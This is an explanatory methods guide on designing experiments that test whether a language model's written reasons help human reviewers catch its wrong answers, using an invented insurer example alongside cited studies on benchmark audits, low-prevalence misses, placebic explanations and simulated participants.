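Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft answers to customers' questions about their policies. A reviewer reads each draft and either sends it or rejects it, and a colleague rewrites the rejected ones. The model can also write a short reason for each answer, quoting a clause from the policy, and the insurer wants to know whether reviewers should see these reasons. (The figures about this insurer are invented.)

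### The claim and the sample

The researchers start by writing down the claim they want to test: "Reviewers who see the model's reasons reject more of its wrong answers than reviewers who see only the answers." They should also decide, before they see the results, how large an effect would matter to the insurer and how many extra right answers it would accept losing to mistaken rejections.

The study has to use errors the model actually made, because the claim is about this particular model. Inserted errors might be enough if the researchers only wanted to know whether a quoted clause can make an answer easier to check.

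Next, they randomly select 3,000 questions that customers asked in the past three months. They run the model on each one, using the same version, instructions and documents as the insurer. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they keep the first answer rather than choosing the most interesting one. They save each answer and its reason unedited, even if the reason is clumsy or doesn't fit the answer. If they have to remove customers' names, they do so before running the model, because editing the text afterwards could create mismatches that the model didn't produce.

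Researchers should set rules in advance for excluding any unusable questions, and report how many questions each rule removed. González and colleagues excluded right answers with poor reasons, which researchers should avoid doing.

### Confirming the errors

An answer can differ from the reference answer and still be right. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which models write code that has to pass a set of tests. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were so strict that they failed working code, while others checked so little that incomplete code could pass. A researcher who took model errors from such a benchmark would show participants some right answers labelled as wrong and some wrong answers labelled as right.

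OpenAI used an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these in more depth, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks. The other 445 tasks didn't get this close review, so neither count includes any faults that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole benchmark, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests but not tests that let wrong code through.

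For the insurer, two policy specialists should judge each answer independently, without seeing the model's reason, and a third should settle disagreements. The reason should be hidden because a persuasive one can mislead an expert, as seems to have happened to a doctor who helped prepare *FindTheFlaws*. Some answers will remain disputed, and the researchers should report these separately, since dropping them would leave only the clear-cut errors.

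Having specialists check all 3,000 answers is expensive, so the researchers might first use a second language model to flag suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 500, and the specialists find that 250 of these are wrong. They also check a random 500 of the 2,500 unflagged answers and find 10 wrong ones, which suggests about 50 among all the unflagged answers. The model being studied is then wrong on about 300 of the 3,000 answers, or 10%. If the specialists had checked only the flagged answers, the estimate would have left out about a sixth of the errors, probably including some of the hardest to spot.

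Skipping the specialists altogether would also distort the measured effect, because half the flagged answers are right. If the reasons raise the rejection rate by 12 percentage points for wrong answers and 4 for right answers, the researchers would report an 8-point increase for their supposed errors, when the true increase for errors is 12 points.

### Drawing the answers and assigning them

The researchers want 100 wrong answers for the study. They draw 90 at random from the 250 flagged errors and add the 10 that the filter missed. Each of the 90 stands for 250 ÷ 90, or about 2.8, of the model's errors. Each of the 10 stands for 5, because the specialists checked only a fifth of the unflagged answers.

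The researchers use these numbers as weights when they calculate averages. If reviewers reject half of the flagged errors but only a fifth of the ones the filter missed, the plain average is 47%, while the weighted average is 45%. The difference is small, but it grows if the researchers include many more errors of a rare kind. They can do this safely as long as they know each error's chance of selection. Nobody knows that chance for hand-picked errors, so weighting can't correct for how they were chosen.

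They draw 100 right answers in the same way. Each reviewer then judges 10 wrong and 10 right answers in random order, and a computer randomly assigns the reviewer to see the reasons or not. All 200 answers appear both with and without reasons, so the two groups judge the same answers.

The fraud-detection experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues used different transactions in each condition. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated how the retailer's fraud model would have done by itself on each set. It would have lost 10.2% of the possible revenue on one set and 16.4% on another. The model was the same, so the 6.2-point gap came from the transactions. That gap was larger than any difference between the analysts' own results, which ranged from 9.2% to 11.6% across the four conditions that Martin and colleagues compared.

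Each reviewer could instead see reasons for half the answers and not for the rest. That takes fewer people, because it compares each reviewer with themselves. But reviewers may learn from the reasons what the model tends to get wrong and use that knowledge on the answers without reasons, which would make the measured effect too small.

### Right and wrong answers need separate results

Reviewers who reject more of everything will also reject more errors, so a study should measure false alarms as well as caught errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings for teaching videos, reports that experts caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. It also measures noticing an error separately from acting on it. Experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, not much more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct output. The insurer's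 researchers should therefore record whether reviewers stop an answer as well as whether they doubt it.

A single average can also hide where assistance fails to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy well above the baseline on the questions the model got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong.

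Researchers can also split checking behaviour by whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one particular display of a language model's uncertainty were more likely to click on links when the answer was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%). People in the baseline condition didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones.

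With separate results, the researchers can also correct for having shown so many errors. If e is the error rate in use:

Change in accuracy = e × (change in rejection of wrong answers) + (1 − e) × (change in acceptance of right answers)

Suppose the reasons raise the share of wrong answers that people reject by 12 percentage points and lower the share of right answers they accept by 4. In the study, where half the answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points (0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 4). At the insurer's real error rate of 10%, it falls by 2.4 points (0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.4). The reasons improve accuracy only if more than a quarter of the answers are wrong.

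The reasons might still be worth showing. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but sending a customer a wrong answer may be much worse than rewriting a right one. At a 10% error rate, showing the reasons is better overall if sending a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

### When errors are rare

The correction assumes that reviewers would treat an answer the same way whether half or a tenth of the answers were wrong. Research on searching for rare targets makes this doubtful. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

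*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search to examine why people miss more targets when targets are rare. It found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other items. It did find a large shift, of about 1.8 standard deviations, in how much evidence they needed before saying that a target was there.

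The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Caruso and colleagues also cite categorisation experiments without feedback in which people instead applied a category more freely as it became rare.

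Being told that targets are rare may be enough to cause misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they got no feedback during the main part of the experiment. A majority vote among seven students increased the miss rate, because most students were already missing the average target.

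Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same happens to the insurer's reviewers, an engaging 20-minute study could overestimate how many errors they catch in their routine work.

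The people in these studies did not read a language model's answers, so the size of the effect on reviewers is unknown. But if reviewers become more reluctant to reject answers when errors are rare, the effects of the reasons may also change. If the effects on accuracy at a 10% error rate were +6 points for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, instead of +12 and −4, overall accuracy would fall by 0.3 points rather than the 2.4 that the correction predicts.

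The researchers can check this by giving some reviewers a set of answers with the real error rate. If 100 reviewers judge 40 answers each and a tenth are wrong, they will encounter wrong answers 400 times in total. If they reject the same wrong answers about as often as the main group does, the correction is probably safe. Otherwise, the insurer should rely on these reviewers' results, even though they are less precise.

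Practice and feedback should also match the job. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the main stream at 20% but varied their share among the cases that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the feedback cases were cancerous than when 20% were. The insurer could use the same method to keep reviewers alert, but in a study, practice with a balanced set of answers could make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work.

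### Comparing real and inserted errors in one experiment

Researchers can test whether inserted errors give a misleading result by showing reasons to half the reviewers and, within each half, showing some reviewers the model's own errors and others inserted ones. The table shows hypothetical rejection rates for wrong answers.

| Source of errors | Answer only | Answer and reason | Effect of the reason |
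|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Inserted | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

The important result is the 15-point difference between the two effects. If reviewers merely rejected inserted errors more often in both columns, that would show that inserted errors are easier to catch, but not that they exaggerate the value of the reasons.

How researchers insert errors should depend on what they want to learn. To find out whether an error's origin matters by itself, they should match the inserted and real errors on topic, severity and how often people catch them without help. OpenAI's comparison of bugs didn't do this. Researchers who instead want to know whether the usual way of inserting errors produces misleading results should insert them that way and leave any differences from real errors in place.

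When researchers alter a model's answer, the model's original reason may no longer fit. They can edit the reason or ask the model to defend the altered answer, but neither kind of reason comes from the process that produced the model's own answer. They should report which method they used, because the study then compares errors together with their reasons.

This design needs many people. To detect a single effect, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

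n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the baseline rejection rate and d is the effect to detect. The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a baseline of 50%, an effect of 15 points and one decision per person, n is about 175, so the study needs 350 people.

Estimating the difference between two effects requires four rates, instead of the two needed for a single effect, which doubles the random variation in the estimate. Detecting a difference of 15 points requires about 350 people in each of the four cells, or 1,400 in total. If the true difference is half as large, the total rises to about 5,600.

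Having each person judge several errors reduces these numbers. With ten wrong answers per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 among each reviewer's decisions, the study would need about 67 reviewers per cell, or just under 270 in all. However, this calculation includes only the variation between people, not the variation between errors.

### Enough different errors

If all 1,400 people judged the same real error and the same inserted one, the researchers couldn't tell whether any difference in the judgments came from the errors' origins or from something peculiar to either error, such as an unusually clear clause in the policy. Recruiting more people would only make the results for those two errors more precise.

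Suppose the effect of a reason varies from error to error with a standard deviation of 20 points. With unlimited reviewers, the average effect over k randomly drawn errors would still have a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 20 ÷ √k points:

| Different errors | Standard error from the choice of errors alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 points |
| 25 | 4 points |
| 100 | 2 points |

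Comparing two sources increases the uncertainty by a factor of √2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, the researchers would then need at least 28 different errors of each kind, no matter how many reviewers they recruited. With a realistic number of reviewers they would need more, so the insurer's study uses 100.

Each reviewer can judge ten of these, chosen at random. The analysis should treat both the reviewers and the errors as samples from larger groups, for example with a mixed-effects model that allows for variation in both. An analysis that allows only for differences between reviewers will make the result look more certain than it is.

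Collecting errors is harder when the model is very accurate. At an error rate of 1%, the researchers would expect to run about 10,000 questions to collect 100 errors. Running the model on that many questions is easy, but having specialists check every answer is a lot of work. As errors become rarer, it therefore becomes more useful to filter the answers first and then check a random sample of those the filter didn't flag.

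### What to compare the reasons with

Reviewers who see an answer with a reason differ in several ways from reviewers who work alone. They have the answer, some extra text to read, and whatever information the text contains. Separate control groups can isolate these:

| Group | What the researchers learn by adding it |
|---|---|
| No AI | How hard the questions are for people alone, and whether the AI helps at all |
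| Answer only | What the reason adds to the answer |
| Answer and empty reason | Whether the content of the reason matters, or just having something to read |

Reviewers in the first group have no draft to accept or reject, so they answer the question themselves. The researchers then compare how often each group's final answers are right.

An empty reason looks like an explanation but gives no useful information. For the insurer, it might be "This answer follows from the terms of the customer's policy", padded to the same length as a real reason. Psychologists call such explanations placebic, after the placebo in a drug trial.

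*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested empty explanations in chess. Online workers practised puzzles on two tactics. After an incorrect move, they saw a recommended move alone, with an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous"), or with an informative one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). They then solved test puzzles without help. Solving a puzzle faster and in fewer moves earned a higher score.

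| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people given empty explanations did significantly better than those given none. In the test, people who had received informative explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones. If the researchers had measured only practice performance and compared it only with that of a group without explanations, they could have concluded that a sentence with no content was a useful explanation.

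The study by Shymanski and colleagues doesn't support everything its abstract claims. They write that most explanations, whatever their quality, increase satisfaction, but people were no more satisfied with empty explanations than with none. People given informative explanations also didn't do significantly better in the test than people given none. Much of the screen blurred briefly when an explanation appeared, which may have slowed people down or annoyed them. After the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts, only 70 people remained in the test results. The researchers had also written the explanations themselves, and they measured what people learned about chess, not whether people caught an AI's mistakes.

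For the insurer, testing empty reasons is most useful if the real reasons appear to work. If reviewers reject just as many wrong answers with empty reasons, the extra text may simply be slowing them down, and a cheaper prompt to slow down might work as well. If money is short, the researchers could leave out the group without AI, but they need the answer-only group to test their claim.

### Screening with simulated participants

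The insurer may have six ways to present a reason but only enough reviewers to test two. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing among them with simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. Researchers train a separate machine-learning model to do the participants' task with the same information participants would get. They train one model for each type of explanation and one without any explanation, then compare the models' accuracy on new cases. An explanation that helps the trained model must contain some information useful for the task.

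Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and explanations from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In one test, the task was to determine whether increasing a particular feature would increase a model's output. They also gave this task to 20 online workers per condition.

| Explanation | Trained model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
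|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The simulation correctly ranked LIME first, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do. The smaller differences between methods didn't carry over to the human study. SHAP came second for the trained model and last for people, although the differences among the bottom three weren't significant in the human study. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against drawing much from small differences.

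Martin and colleagues tried the method on the fraud-detection study. Their simulations showed no significant advantage for any explanation over the fraud model's score alone, which matches the result with real analysts. This supports the method somewhat, but each simulation was evaluated on only 500 transactions, so the simulations could have missed a modest benefit. They also predicted individual analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did, so they reached a similar overall result without reproducing how the analysts decided.

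Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried to make simulated users more like people by limiting how complex a rule they could learn and, in some conditions, how many features they could consider (*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*). They then tested 17 predicted differences between explanations on people who were treating imaginary aliens. Seven held for participants as a whole, and none went in the opposite direction. Among the better-scoring half of participants, 13 held, but an insurer can't know in advance who its best reviewers will be and needs the explanation to work for all of them. The groups were small (median ten people), so some of the failed predictions may be correct. Only 156 of the 287 recruits had passed the comprehension checks.

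In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers from small tables. They turned the strategies they heard into a model of human memory and reasoning, and fitted it to the decisions of 335 online participants. The model closely reproduced average accuracy. But when participants had explanations showing how strongly each feature counted for or against an answer, an ordinary neural network fitted individual participants better on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable parameters. The researchers say that conclusive claims still need studies with real users.

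For the insurer's study, the researchers could train a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with and without each type of reason. If a type doesn't improve the classifier, they might drop it, though reviewers may have knowledge of insurance that the classifier lacks. If a type does improve the classifier, reviewers may still overlook the signal.

The classifier also can't show whether a reason will mislead people. It learns from examples labelled right and wrong, so it learns to ignore confident wording if that wording doesn't predict correctness, but a tired reviewer may still be swayed by it. Overreliance is one of the main things these studies measure, so simulated participants can help researchers choose what to test but can't replace testing with people.

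### When no model exists yet

If the insurer hasn't built its system yet, the researchers may not have to invent its outputs. They can give a general-purpose language model the same questions and policy documents, or run an early prototype. The errors will be real, though they may differ from those of the finished system.

If no model can do the task even roughly, the researchers will have to simulate one. They should include several kinds of error, especially plausible ones, and let software assign them to cases at random, as Jansen and Colombo suggest.

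The results should give the effect of each kind of error separately, so that the insurer can estimate the overall effect once it has a working model and knows how common each kind is. The insurer should then repeat at least a small version of the study with that model's own answers and reasons.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a study of explanations should give:

- the claim, the main measure and the smallest effect that would matter, with the date when the researchers fixed them
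- the model, its version and settings, and how the researchers chose the inputs
- who or what produced the outputs, errors and explanations, and any edits to them
- who confirmed the errors, what they could see and how often they disagreed
- each selection rule, the chance of selection for each group of outputs, and the number excluded
- the error rate in the study and in use, and what participants knew about it
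- the number of different errors, as well as the number of participants and decisions
- how the researchers assigned conditions, and what feedback and practice participants received
- results for right and wrong outputs separately, by kind of error where possible, with margins of uncertainty
- the control groups, including the exact wording of any empty explanation
- the outputs and explanations themselves, if privacy allows, so that others can judge how realistic the errors are
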